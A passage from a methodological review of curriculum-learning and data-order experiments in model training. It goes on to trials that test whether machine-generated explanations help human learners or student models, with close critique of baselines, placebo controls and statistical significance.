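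Wu and colleagues ran every combination of order and schedule on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs, with three seeds for the equivalent of 100 epochs. Many curricula beat the average ordinary run, but the best of 180 schedules will score high partly by luck. They therefore selected the ordinary baseline in the same way, dividing 540 ordinary runs into 180 groups of three and taking the best group. No combination was significantly better than that baseline. Random order had the best average on CIFAR-10 and the best single run on CIFAR-100.

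Easiest-first training did help when the training budget was cut to five epochs' worth of steps, and it helped more at one epoch, but hardest-first training did not help. With the shortest budget, the random curriculum also consistently beat ordinary training, so concentrating on fewer images was useful in itself. Using easy images helped further, but this may be because of which images the model saw rather than their order. Many of the best schedules kept the pool small for much of the run, so the model repeated easy images and saw hard ones rarely or never. Training on the same images with the same repetitions, but in shuffled order, would separate the two effects.

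Easiest-first training also performed best when 20% to 80% of the CIFAR-100 labels were scrambled. Selection is the more likely cause here, because with 20% and 60% of the labels scrambled, the best schedules never reached the mislabelled images. The pattern was the same on larger collections of food photographs, where easiest-first training had no significant benefit in full-length training on clean labels but a clear benefit when training was short or labels were noisy.

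Wu and colleagues warn against extending these results to very different tasks, but the random curriculum has also matched easy-to-hard orders in a small language model. Toborek and colleagues trained BERT-tiny on text from Wikipedia and its simplified-English edition, with 15 seeds per condition. Perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns the actual words higher probability, was 69.6 with ordinary random sampling and 68.1 with a random curriculum. Curricula sorted by sentence length, word rarity and readability scored 69.1, 66.7 and 68.1, none significantly better than random sampling.

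### Influence scores against a simple word count

In most of their influence curricula, Schoenegger and colleagues trained the model on the full dataset in every epoch instead of on a growing pool. Exposure was therefore equal, and only the order and the batches differed from the random baseline. They trained RoBERTa, which learns to fill in missing words, and Llama, which learns to predict the next word, both with roughly 100 million weights. They used a 10-million-word collection of child-directed speech, dialogue, subtitles, encyclopedia articles and books, and two variants of it. Both variants had an equal number of words from each of five difficulty levels, and one of them also had documents of exactly 100 words. With 14 orders for each combination of model and dataset, they trained 84 models.

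The table compares random order with three of the curricula. The influence curricula shown give extra weight to documents that stay influential over several epochs. The word-variety curriculum sorts documents by how many different words they use within short stretches of text, which requires no model. Gains are in percentage points of average benchmark accuracy.

| Model and dataset | Random order | Influence, ascending | Influence, descending | Word variety |
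|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, original | 46.6% | +8.7 | +10.7 | +11.0 |
| RoBERTa, equal words | 51.2% | +8.0 | +4.5 | +3.8 |
| RoBERTa, equal words and lengths | 49.2% | +4.0 | +3.1 | +2.6 |
| Llama, original | 54.1% | +1.3 | +4.3 | +3.1 |
| Llama, equal words | 53.6% | +3.1 | +2.4 | +1.9 |
| Llama, equal words and lengths | 52.3% | +0.4 | −1.8 | −0.7 |

Neither direction is consistently better. Ascending influence does better in four rows and descending in two, and the other influence curricula show no clear preference. If the gain came from presenting typical examples first, or last, one direction should have done consistently better.

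Ordering by word variety gained 3.6 points on average, against 4.2 for ascending influence and 3.9 for descending influence, so it reproduced 85% to 93% of the average gain without using a model. Varied vocabulary may make a text harder to learn from, so word variety is not a meaningless placebo. But an influence method should beat a score this easy to compute, and here the advantage is small. On the original dataset, RoBERTa also gained 11.8 points when the researchers arranged the sources by hand from easy to hard, and 9.5 when they put texts with common words first.

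Computing the influence scores for a dataset took about 44 GPU-hours on average, compared with about 9 to train one model, although some of the scoring ran on slower hardware.

The size of the gains is also uncertain, because Schoenegger and colleagues trained only one model per cell. The 13 curricula in each row share a single random-order run as their baseline, so if that run went badly, every gain in the row is too large. This is a particular concern for RoBERTa on the original dataset, where all 13 curricula beat random order by 3.0 to 12.4 points. The baseline there scored 46.6%, the lowest of the six baselines, while three reference models from the competition that supplied the data scored about 50%. The published p-values can't show whether the baseline was unusually low, because a single run gives no information about variation between runs, but a few more random-order runs would.

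### Grouping similar examples

Schoenegger and colleagues suggest that the gain may come from grouping. Sorting by any score puts documents with similar scores into the same batch, whichever end of the list comes first. That would explain why the direction of the sort made no consistent difference and why sorting by word variety did nearly as well.

Other results in the paper fit this suggestion. The influence and word-variety orders produced similar gains, even though they seem to have been almost unrelated. The rank correlation with word variety differed by only 0.047 between descending and ascending influence. Since reversing a list flips the sign of its correlation, both correlations were probably close to zero. Shuffling documents within blocks of 1,000 made no reliable difference. The grouping account predicts this, because each batch held about 2,000 documents, so the shuffling left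 most batches nearly intact.

One curriculum kept the grouping but removed the steady progression. It divided the documents into ten segments by influence and alternated between high and low segments. RoBERTa gained 10.2 points on the original dataset and 6.7 on the equal-words dataset, where Llama gained 4.2. In the other three cases, the effect was at most about half a point in either direction. Some of the largest gains therefore did not require a steady progression.

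However, grouping documents of similar influence in batches cannot be sufficient. Two other curricula did this too, but went through the segments one at a time without returning to earlier ones, and Llama's accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on all three datasets. On the original dataset, RoBERTa gained 11.0 points with the descending version and 3.0 with the ascending version, so direction may matter when training never returns to earlier segments.

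A direct test of the grouping account needs four conditions:

- ordinary random order;
- the influence-sorted order;
- the batches from the influence-sorted order, presented in random sequence;
- batches of documents that are alike in some simple feature, such as length, also in random sequence.

If the gain persists when the sorted batches come in random order, the progression from low to high influence is not responsible for it. If batches grouped by length do just as well, the influence scores are unnecessary too. Length may explain the gain, since the gains in the table were generally smallest on the dataset in which every document had 100 words. Each condition would need the same number of epochs and several seeds. Adding a condition with randomly assigned but fixed batches would show whether repeatedly grouping the same documents together has an effect of its own.

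### Discarding the least influential half

One of the 14 curricula selects data instead of sorting it. In each epoch, it drops the least influential half of the documents, shuffles the rest and repeats them until the word count matches that of the other curricula.

The paper describes the curriculum's performance in two incompatible ways. The conclusion presents it as the best curriculum, citing its 12.4-point gain for RoBERTa on the original dataset. But the discussion of data sources counts it among the worst influence curricula for every dataset and both models, and the limitations section attributes its lower performance to a poor balance of sources. Neither description fits all the published scores. The curriculum was the best for RoBERTa on the original dataset and competitive on the other two, where RoBERTa gained 4.5 and 4.4 points. It was of little use to Llama, whose scores changed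 by +0.2, +0.9 and −1.2 points on the three datasets.

On the original dataset, more than 90% of the kept documents were child-directed speech. Child-directed speech makes up 54% of the dataset's documents but only 28% of its words, so these documents are shorter than average. One pass through the kept documents therefore covers well under half of the dataset's words, and the model must repeat them more than twice as often as under random order to train on the same total number of words.

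Schoenegger and colleagues did not train on a random half of the documents, so the 12.4 points could come from influence, the repetition or the change in sources. Training on a random half would control only for the repetition. A second control should also match the share of child-directed speech and the document lengths, two kinds of feature that made a large difference in the experiment by Su and colleagues.

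### Evidence that order has an effect

In the shuffled-subset test from *Beyond Random Sampling*, described earlier, a language model with half a billion weights did better when trained on ordered text than on the same text shuffled, so the difference came from the order or the batches. The test used three curricula whose performance had peaked before the end of training. One sorted web text by range of vocabulary, another sorted it by length, and the third introduced it gradually according to how compressible it was.

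The comparison somewhat favours the ordered version. The researchers cut off each subset where the ordered run had its highest benchmark average, so that score includes any luck that contributed to the peak. Choosing the cut-off in one run and testing it in another with a new seed would remove this advantage. The researchers ran six of their best curricula three times each and found consistent gains over random order, but they report no repeats for the shuffled subsets.

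Another experiment in the same study is more convincing. One model trained on 10 billion tokens sorted by range of vocabulary, and another trained on the same tokens in random order. Both then continued on the same 10 billion new, shuffled tokens. The model that started with sorted text finished 2.6% ahead. Selection cannot explain this, because both models trained on the same text, and recency cannot explain it either, because both finished on the same shuffled material. Grouping within batches remains a possible cause, which could be tested by reversing the order of the sorted phase. A version that continued from the sorted run's best checkpoint was 3.5% ahead, but it had skipped part of the first 10 billion tokens, so selection may have contributed.

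Some of the study's other curricula change the mix of data as well as the order. With quadratic pacing, about a quarter of the tokens come from the hardest tenth of the text and less than 1% from the easiest tenth, while random sampling draws equally from both. A model trained on this schedule, with difficulty measured by readability, finished 1.6% above the baseline. Part of that gain could come from training on more difficult text, and the study did not test this by training on the same data in shuffled order.

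In *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*, Elgaar and Amiri (2026) kept the data constant and tested the effect of reversing its order. They trained models with 14 million to 1 billion weights on 300 billion tokens, and each model saw every passage once. One curriculum sorted passages by verb variation, the number of different verbs divided by the square root of the total number of verbs. For a 31-million-weight model, ascending order gave better accuracy late in training than random order. Descending order lowered accuracy through most of training and removed the late advantage. Both directions keep the same passages next to each other, so grouping cannot explain the difference between them.

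The text the model was trained on last might explain the result. Passages with low verb variation are often code, markup or lists, while those with high variation are more often ordinary web text. The reversed model therefore ended its training on a good deal of code and markup, but the eight tests are mostly in ordinary English. Elgaar and Amiri acknowledge that their orders also change the mix of sources over time. To separate the two effects, they propose sorting within each source or keeping the mix the same at every stage.

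A measure of deterioration in the model's output layer rose sharply late in training under random order, less under the reversed order, and least under the ascending order. Sorting in either direction thus seems to have prevented much of the deterioration, which is compatible with a benefit from grouping, but the direction also had an effect. The reversed order was tested with only one model size and one score.

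The benefits shrank as the models grew. On one type of grammatical question, verb-variation order raised accuracy by 12 to 19 points for the three smallest models and by 1 point at 160 million weights, but lowered it by 1.5 points at 410 million. Elgaar and Amiri singled out this question type because it showed a recurring difference, so its average gain of about 9 points overstates the curriculum's general effect. Sorting by word frequency lowered accuracy on another question type by 14 points on average.

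Toborek and colleagues found that training on simplified articles first and ordinary ones second gave a perplexity of 65.3, compared with 69.6 for a random mixture and 70.3 for the reversed order. Recency does not explain this effect, because the model that ended on ordinary text did slightly better even on simplified text, at 57.8 against 59.2 for the model that ended on simplified text. However, the better order received about 15% more updates than its reverse, because each phase continued until the model stopped improving. People had decided which articles were simple, so the result supports human judgement of difficulty but is little evidence for scores that come from a model.

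### Order in fine-tuning

Results on data order are harder to interpret in fine-tuning. In *What Makes a Good Curriculum?*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama, Mistral and Gemma models on 20,000 mathematics problems. They sorted the problems by features such as the number of reasoning steps and by measures of the model's confidence, then compared ascending and descending order with a shuffled baseline on five tests.

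They conclude that no direction is best for every model, task and measure. For example, when problems were ordered by perplexity, calculated over the model's whole answer, starting with low-perplexity problems beat the reverse on all five tests for both Gemma and Llama, but on only one of five for Mistral. These 15 comparisons come from three pairs of training runs, so a lucky run could affect five of them at once.

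Jia and colleagues also write that curricula based on problem difficulty consistently beat random order, but in their published figures only 68 of the 120 scores for these curricula are above the shuffled baseline. The exception is ASDiv, a set of relatively easy word problems, where 22 of 24 scores are higher. Both easy-to-hard and hard-to-easy orders improved scores there, so going from easy to hard cannot be the reason. Grouping problems of similar difficulty could be, or the shuffled runs may have scored low by chance, which would make every curriculum for a model look better because they all share one baseline. Each test had 512 problems, so an accuracy near 60% has a margin of error of about 4 points, not counting variation between training runs.

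Order might also affect reliability more than it affects the best score. In *Similarity-Guided Curriculum Fine-Tuning of LLMs for Neural Architecture Synthesis*, Vijayakumar, Timofte and Ignatov (2026) fine-tuned a code-writing model to design image classifiers. Their curriculum moved from closely similar reference designs to more varied ones. For the control, they ran five of its steps in a random order. They scored each epoch by multiplying the share of 15 generated designs that worked by the accuracy of the best one.

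Random order's best score exceeded the curriculum's or came within 0.001 of it at four of the five steps. The best scores averaged 0.39 for random order and 0.38 for the curriculum. Vijayakumar and colleagues conclude that the curriculum mainly makes training more stable, partly because one epoch under random order produced no working designs. The evidence for this is weak, because the curriculum averaged 0.26 over epochs and random order 0.24, a smaller gap than the 0.05 they treat as noise. Random order also had the higher average at two of the five steps, and they tried only one random order.

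They also compared the curriculum model with the original model, which had not gone through the earlier curriculum stages. A test of two orders would have missed this comparison. On varied reference designs, the original model produced working designs in up to 47% of attempts, and the curriculum model in 7%. When the researchers automatically repaired small errors in the code, both reached 53%. The earlier stages therefore gave no measurable benefit at this point, whatever their order.

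Jia and colleagues included the random-selection control that the discard-half curriculum lacked. They divided the problems into thirds by each of five scores, trained a Llama model on each third separately, and compared it with a model trained on a random third. Each model trained on the same amount of data, so a difference reflects which problems the score selected. For token-level entropy, a measure of the model's uncertainty about the next word, the most uncertain third helped most on the easier tests and the least uncertain third on the harder ones. For the other scores, the middle third generally did best. Five scores, three thirds and four tests gave 60 results to search for patterns, so anyone who picks a selection rule from them should check it with new runs and a test they didn't use to choose it.

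## Human learners: separating explanations from lesson order and practice

Lesson order affects people as well as models. A good order can make the explanations taught with it look useful, and so can practice. Someone who studies explanations usually also solves exercises, sees which answers were right and gets used to the interface, so a better final score could come from any of these. Researchers can train a model twice from the same initial weights, once with explanations and once without, but a person can't forget one lesson before starting the other. Most studies therefore compare separate groups, and the differences between people add noise, which larger groups can reduce.

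### Comprehension as accuracy on new cases

In 1988, the AI researcher Donald Michie proposed calling a learning system "ultra-strong" if it could teach people what it had learned well enough to improve their performance. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) restates the idea as a test in which an explanation is comprehensible if people can use it correctly.

Stephen Muggleton and colleagues turned this into a measurement. One group briefly studies examples, and another studies an explanation that a machine produced from the same examples. Both then answer new questions without looking back. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (2020), from the same research group, defines the explanatory effect as

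E_ex = C_ex − C

where C_ex is the average accuracy of people who had the explanation and C that of people who taught themselves. A positive value means that the explanation helped, and a negative value that it did harm. This is the same subtraction as E − B, without a placebo group to show whether the content is responsible.

The 2020 study found that explanations can both help and harm learners. A program learned rules for winning noughts and crosses in one, two or three moves. People played a disguised version of the game so that they couldn't rely on habit. They took a pre-test of 15 positions, trained on nine questions with the correct move revealed, and took a post-test with the original positions rotated and flipped. One group also saw explanations during training. Since both groups practised and received feedback, practice alone cannot explain a difference between them.

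The analysis covered 58 of the 90 people recruited online, all with middling pre-test scores. On positions winnable in two moves, the group with explanations did better after training than the self-taught group (p = .028). The groups did not differ on one-move wins. On three-move wins, people did worse after reading the explanations than before (p = .005). The researchers propose a "cognitive window", in which an explanation helps only if it is simple enough to learn and saves effort over working out the answer unaided. The benefit is less certain than the harm, because only the harm meets the threshold of about .017 set by a standard correction for testing three types of position. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect.

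### A trial of lesson order and explanations

In the sorting experiment, Ai and colleagues varied lesson order and explanations in a 2×2 factorial design. The lessons led up to merge sort, an efficient method that repeatedly merges short sorted sequences into longer ones. Half the participants learned merging before sorting, and the other half learned sorting first. Some participants in each half received explanations of merging that the researchers built from machine-learned rules.

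Participants arranged fruits by weight, using an on-screen balance to compare two at a time. In each of six merging exercises, they chose between two arrangements and learned whether they were right. The explained groups then saw, in words and pictures, which fruits to compare at each step and where the wrong arrangement failed. The other groups saw blank white boxes instead. In four sorting exercises, everyone learned how many comparisons a robot had needed and tried to use fewer. Nobody received explanations of sorting, because these would have revealed merging to people who hadn't studied it yet. Participants also answered five test questions on merging and eight on sorting, and every group took the sorting test last.

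The score for each answer was Spearman's rank correlation between the participant's order and the correct one, which is 1 for a perfect answer. If the correlation was negative, the researchers dropped the minus sign and halved the value, reasoning that someone who sorts in the wrong direction has still understood part of the task. For example, the order 1, 2, 6, 3, 4, 5 scores 0.66, and a perfectly reversed list scores 0.5. The score doesn't depend on the number of comparisons, and a patient person with a balance can sort any list correctly by a slow method, so a high score may reflect care rather than an efficient strategy.

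Ai and colleagues expected teaching merging first to work better because a learner who already has merging as a building block has fewer possibilities to search. In their formal model, the sorting rules then need three clauses built from eight operations, instead of five clauses built from six. By a rough measure, this reduces the search from 6⁵ = 7,776 possibilities to 8³ = 512.

Before the lessons, participants took an eight-minute reasoning test in which they completed patterns of shapes. The researchers recruited 124 people and analysed the 79 whose scores were within one standard deviation of the mean, which left 19 or 20 in each group. Excluding people based on a test taken before the lessons need not bias the comparison, but it removed more than a third of the sample. The researchers could have kept everyone by adjusting statistically for reasoning scores instead.

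Order had a significant effect on the sorting scores (F = 10.4, p = .001). Explanations had no significant effect on merging or sorting scores, and there was no evidence of an interaction. The average sorting scores below are calculated from the published results for each sorting strategy.

| Average sorting score | With explanations | Without explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Merging first | 0.75 | 0.83 |
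| Sorting first | 0.71 | 0.70 |

### How far the scores support each conclusion

The merging-first groups may also have done better because they had learned sorting more recently. The sorting test came last, so they took it straight after their sorting exercises, while people who learned sorting first had the whole merging lesson in between and may have forgotten more. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that such recency effects are possible. Giving the merging-first groups an unrelated task as long as the merging lesson before the test would have evened out the delay.

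The order effect is probably also less certain than its p-value suggests. If all 632 answers are treated as independent, the published averages and standard deviations give an F of 10.5, almost exactly the reported value. But the answers came from only 79 people, and one person's answers tend to resemble each other. If the correlation between one person's answers were 0.3, F would fall to about 3.4 and the effect would no longer be significant at the 5% level. Researchers make the same error with models when they count test questions, instead of training runs, as independent samples.

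The groups given explanations scored about 0.04 lower on average than the groups without them. With the same correlation of 0.3, the 95% interval for the effect of explanations would run from about −0.13 to +0.06. A large benefit for sorting is therefore unlikely, but a modest benefit or considerable harm remains possible. A 2×2 trial needs about 200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a main effect of 0.4 standard deviations, and about 800 for an interaction of the same size.

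The null result also applies only to explanations of merging. These could help on the sorting test only if people transferred what they had learned to a different task. Ai and colleagues had predicted no benefit for merging itself, reasoning that the learned rule takes as much effort to apply as an unaided solution. They treat the non-significant difference as confirmation, but they did not run an equivalence test, and groups this small could easily miss a real effect.

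The blank boxes would have been a greater problem if the explanations had raised scores. People with explanations had more to read and saw a worked example for each exercise, so a gain could have come from spending longer on the material. Text of the same length that only restated the correct answer would have controlled for the extra time.

### The evidence from sorting strategies

Despite the test scores, Ai and colleagues conclude that explanations helped people adopt better strategies. They base this on the order in which participants weighed the fruits. They compared each sequence of weighings with those of 24 sorting programs and counted a match when both compared largely the same pairs in a similar order. For each group, they then identified the strategy whose share of answers grew most between the sorting exercises and the sorting test.

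| Group | Strategy that grew most | People who used it in the exercises | People who used it in the test | Score with this strategy | Score with others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging first, explained | Quick sort | 7 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 0.83 | 0.73 |
| Merging first, unexplained | Merge sort | 2 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Sorting first, explained | Dictionary sort | 4 of 20 | 10 of 20 | 0.89 | 0.68 |
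| Sorting first, unexplained | Insertion sort | 7 of 19 | 18 of 19 | 0.88 | 0.64 |

Quick sort, merge sort and dictionary sort save comparisons by dividing the problem into parts, whereas insertion sort does not. The number of learners using the chosen strategy rose significantly in every group except the third, and that strategy scored significantly better than the others in every group except the second. Only the group that learned merging first, with explanations, significantly increased its use of a strategy that both divides the problem and scored better. Ai and colleagues take this as evidence for combining explanations with a good lesson order.

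The increases are hard to interpret because the table counts anyone who used a strategy at least once, and the test had twice as many questions as the exercises. Someone who used quick sort for one question in five throughout would have a 59% chance of using it at least once in four questions and 83% in eight, so part of each increase would appear even if nobody changed strategy.

The timing is also wrong for a before-and-after test of explanations, because people in the merging-first groups had seen the explanations before they began the sorting exercises. A change between the exercises and the test could equally be a delayed effect of the explanations or a result of practice at sorting.

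The trial did include a suitable comparison group, which was taught merging first without explanations. Quick sort's share of answers rose by 6.3 percentage points in the group with explanations and by 3.2 points in the group without them, a small difference that Ai and colleagues did not test. Merge sort, which the lessons were meant to lead to, made up 2.5% of test answers in the group with explanations and 10% in the group without them.

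The scores don't show that explanations led people to a better method either. The explained group's quick-sort answers averaged 0.83, the same as the unexplained group's average across all answers. Within the explained group, quick sort's advantage over other strategies is borderline. The reported p-value is .043, but a two-sided test calculated from the published averages gives between .05 and .09. People who follow any recognisable method may also be more careful than those whose weighings match no program.

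A better test would specify the strategy in advance and directly compare how often the explained and unexplained groups used it. The number of comparisons each person needed would be a simpler measure, since the lessons were meant to teach efficiency.

### Placebo explanations for people

Placebo explanations are uncommon in user studies, and researchers have mostly used them to study trust. In 2019, Eiband and colleagues tested a system that recommended healthy choices and found that real and empty explanations increased users' trust by the same amount. *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski, Brue and Sen, 2025) reviews this and similar studies. In one, people agreed with an AI classifier more often when it gave an empty explanation than when it gave none. In another, empty explanations raised trust when they seemed to come from a person but not from a machine. However, meaningless heatmaps on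 images affected users' confidence differently from meaningful ones, so people sometimes notice the content.

Shymanski and colleagues then ran a trial that measured learning as well as satisfaction. They asked 189 people, split into three equal groups, to choose the best ages for fictional people to start claiming US Social Security payments. Everyone practised on ten cases and saw the best ages after each answer. The first group received nothing else, the second also received explanations with no new information, and the third also received useful explanations based on the calculator that defined the right answers. All three groups then took a ten-case test without explanations.

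| Comparison of groups | Difference in test error | Difference in bonus earned |
|---|---|---|
| Useful and placebo explanations | p = .003 | p = .008 |
| Useful and no explanations | p = .073 | p = .036 |
| Placebo and no explanations | p = .47 | p = .85 |

The useful explanations did better than the placebo on both measures, so reading time or the presence of text can't account for their effect. Their benefit over practice and feedback alone is less clear, since only the bonus differed significantly. The placebo group made slightly larger errors than the group without explanations, but this difference wasn't significant.

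People rated the placebo and the useful explanations as equally satisfying, so satisfaction ratings couldn't have revealed the difference in learning. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) has a similar limitation. In a study with 213 people, trust rose when a system gave explanations, and the format (a picture, a set of rules or ordinary text) made no significant difference. The study had no placebo, so all three formats may have conveyed the content well, or any explanation might have raised trust. Each group rated the system both with and without explanations. If the phase with explanations always came second, growing familiarity could account for part of the increase.

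The Social Security test removed the explanations, but it came directly after the practice and still showed people their errors after each answer. People could therefore keep learning during the test, which would tend to shrink the differences between groups. A test some days later, without feedback, would measure what they had retained. The trial also can't separate the effect of information about the task from the effect of insight into a model, because the calculator being explained also supplied the correct answers.

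### A feedback-only control in a later trial

In a later trial from Muggleton's group, Ai, Langer and colleagues taught people how to choose the most informative test when looking for a fault in an electrical circuit (*Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, 2025). A good test splits the possible faults in half. With eight possible faults, a four-four split yields one bit of information and a two-six split yields 0.81. The researchers scored each choice by the information it yielded, rescaled so that the best available test scored 1.

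The study recruited 150 people and analysed data from 144. All received visual feedback on their answers during the lessons. A control group of 40 received nothing more, 62 also received explanations written by language models, and 42 also received short explanations written by experts. The final test covered circuits and two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in a sorted list. The preregistered analysis found no significant difference between the groups on any of the three (p = .32, .85 and .41).

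Expert explanations compared more favourably in an exploratory analysis of the 56 people who did well on their first trial. Those who received them scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either of the other groups. The language-model explanations again gave no advantage over feedback alone. The researchers suggest that the expert explanations worked better because they were brief and focused on the main rule, which fits the cognitive window.

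This finding needs to be confirmed in a new study, because the researchers also divided people by reading time and looked separately at difficult questions, and with so many subgroups some large differences are likely by chance. If the first trial was part of the final test, which came after the lessons, the explanations could have influenced who counted as a strong starter. Both groups that received explanations also saw highlighting in their feedback that the control group did not. The highlighting can't explain why expert text worked better than language-model text, but it may have contributed to the advantage over feedback alone.

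Language model judges had rated the automatically written explanations above handwritten ones from the group's earlier studies, yet people learned no more from them than from feedback. *Quality Without Usefulness* reports a similar gap in an experiment that used language models as the readers too. Explanations rated as high quality did not improve accuracy on any of five tasks, including one that tested whether earlier explanations helped with a new case that had none. They raised the models' stated confidence, but so did explanations from other cases. A trial with people is needed to find out whether they would respond the same way, especially since the judges' ratings in the circuit trial did not predict what people would learn.

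### Explanations as a warning about a faulty model

In the teaching trials, people learned a task with right answers. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) instead tested whether people learn something about a particular model from explanations. They trained some image classifiers to rely on a planted shortcut, such as a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background. They then asked 200 people how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

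The experiment varied the model, the type of explanation and whether the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts. The explanations were feature attributions, the most influential training examples, or concept scores, which measure how much a prediction depends on a feature the user has named. A control group saw only the model's predictions.

| Median recommendation | Sound model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, warning |
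|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Feature attribution | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores rejected the faulty model. People who were warned but saw only predictions still gave it a 4. Without a warning, no type of explanation brought the median below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the methods are ineffective when the user doesn't know what to look for.

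Comparison with the predictions-only group allows a slightly more favourable reading. Among people who received no warning, the faulty model's median rating was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with every type of explanation, and the researchers report these differences as significant. With influential training examples, the sound model's median rating fell by the same amount, so those explanations may just have made people more cautious. With feature attributions and concept scores, the median fell only for the faulty model, which is some evidence that people used the explanations' content, although medians on a five-point scale are coarse.

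Showing random heatmaps or concept scores to another group would test this, because placebos that made people more cautious in general would lower their ratings of both models. Adebayo and colleagues counted 51 machine-learning researchers or practitioners and 52 people with no knowledge of the field among the 200 participants, so the medians may not describe how specialists would judge the same models.

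*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may reveal unknown shortcuts after all, and proposes a common score for comparing different types of explanation on this task. Such a score can show that explanations of sound and faulty models differ, but testing whether people notice the difference and act on it still requires a control group.

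## Scoring explanations by training or retraining a second model

Models can replace people as the learners in a test of explanations. A model can train on thousands of explained examples, while some earlier trials gave people only 16 or 32. But the score comes from a training run, so anything that changes the training can change the score, whether or not the explanation is true. Researchers use two main designs. In one, they add explanations to a student model's training and check whether its accuracy rises. In the other, they delete the features that an explanation ranks highest, train a new model on what remains and check whether accuracy falls.

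### Students that imitate a teacher

Pruthi and colleagues used a BERT model as the teacher. It classified film reviews as positive or negative with 93.5% accuracy. The explanations were highlights on the 10% of words in each review that an attribution method scored highest. As described earlier, one student trained with the explanations and one without, and neither had them in the test. The value of the explanations is the difference in simulation accuracy A:

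gain = A(student with explanations) − A(student without explanations)

A student can learn from the highlights in two ways. An attention loss adds a penalty when the student's attention weights differ from the highlights:

λ Σⱼ aⱼ log(aⱼ / sⱼ)

Here sⱼ is the student's attention to word *j*, and aⱼ is spread evenly over the highlighted words and close to zero elsewhere. Alternatively, the student can learn the extra task of predicting which words the method highlighted.

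Pruthi and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with two placebos. One placebo highlighted random words. The other, which they call trivial, highlighted the first 10% of the words if the teacher's output was positive and the next 10% if it was negative. The table shows four of their student set-ups. A Bi-LSTM, used here with or without an attention mechanism, is an older type of network that reads a text in both directions.

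| Simulation accuracy (%) | BERT, attention loss, 1,000 reviews | BERT, extra task, 4,000 reviews | Bi-LSTM with attention, attention loss, 1,000 reviews | Bi-LSTM, extra task, 4,000 reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Trivial | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Gradient norm | 91.6 | 94.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
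| Gradient × input | 91.7 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| DeepLIFT | 92.0 | 92.0 | 80.2 | 74.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |

Trivial highlights encode the label, and hiding highlights at test time prevents the student from using that code, but it does not remove training effects. In the last column, attention highlights raised accuracy by 7.0 points, random ones by 4.7 and trivial ones by 6.3. The placebo share for attention is 67% with random highlights and 90% with trivial ones. Predicting random highlights probably acts as regularization, while predicting trivial ones gives the student a second copy of the label to learn from. Pruthi and colleagues conclude that trivial explanations do not beat the no-explanation control, which is true in 11 of their 14 comparisons but not in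 this one.

The reported significance marks don't settle the matter, because DeepLIFT's gain of 3.7 points is marked as significant while the larger gains from both placebos are not. Layer conductance beat random highlights by 3.7 points, integrated gradients by 3.0 and attention by 2.3, while DeepLIFT did 1.0 point worse than random highlights. With 8,000 reviews, the random placebo share for attention fell to 41%.

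The other columns support the attribution methods better. With the attention loss, random highlights did not help either student, and trivial highlights did considerable harm by drawing attention to the opening words, but the better methods still produced gains.

Some of what the students learned was specific to the teacher. The teacher was 93.5% accurate, so a student that always recognised the true sentiment would agree with it on only about 93.5% of reviews. With 8,000 reviews and the extra task, the BERT student agreed with the teacher on 94.9% of reviews without explanations and 96.6% with attention highlights. It must therefore have repeated the teacher's mistakes on at least 1.4% of reviews without explanations and 3.1% with them.

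### How the student's use of explanations affects the score

How useful the same explanations seem can depend on how the student learns from them. In a preliminary experiment, Pruthi and colleagues trained BERT on 600 film reviews in which people had highlighted the decisive passages. The attention loss raised accuracy from 75.5% to 81.5%, but the extra task lowered it slightly, to 75.2%. Both methods raised accuracy when the training set had 1,200 reviews.

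The learning method can also discard part of an explanation. For a question-answering task, experts linked phrases in each question to the phrases in a passage that referred to the same thing. With 500 examples, the student scored 28.9 without explanations and 31.2 with an attention loss that treated all the linked phrases as plain highlights. A loss designed to use the links raised the score to 37.3, so testing only the attention loss would have missed most of the benefit.

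A learning method that suits one type of explanation can therefore bias a comparison. For example, an attention loss seems to favour explanations taken from the teacher's attention. Pruthi and colleagues reply that attention highlights also did well with the extra task, even for the Bi-LSTM that has no attention mechanism. The bias is thus less likely to explain the whole result, though attention's lead was larger for the BERT students, which resemble the teacher.

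They report moderate to high agreement between rankings from different students and learning methods, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.52 (1 would mean identical rankings). For students that differed only in their hyperparameters, they report 0.95. However, the average ranks they publish for four of the five settings give about 0.66, which is hard to reconcile with 0.95.

The measured benefit of explanations also depends on the amount of training data. On another question-answering task, a teacher model's explanations raised the student's score by 7.9 points with 250 examples and by less than 1 point with 16,000. So an explanation can be informative and still add nothing that a student couldn't learn from more examples.

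In the published version of their paper, Pruthi and colleagues recommend averaging over varied students, training-set sizes and learning methods. They compared only explanations of the same format, because a paragraph may contain more information than a set of highlights. The evaluation also has to exclude the extreme case of an "explanation" that lists all the teacher's weights, since it would allow perfect imitation but nobody could understand it.

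The controls described earlier apply here too: random highlights as numerous and as clustered as the real ones, and highlights from a different model trained on the same task. In one check, Pruthi and colleagues removed human highlights at random, and accuracy fell as they removed more (r = −0.72). But this reduced the number of highlights as well as their quality. Moving the highlights to random words instead would keep the number constant.

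### Adjusting for leaked answers

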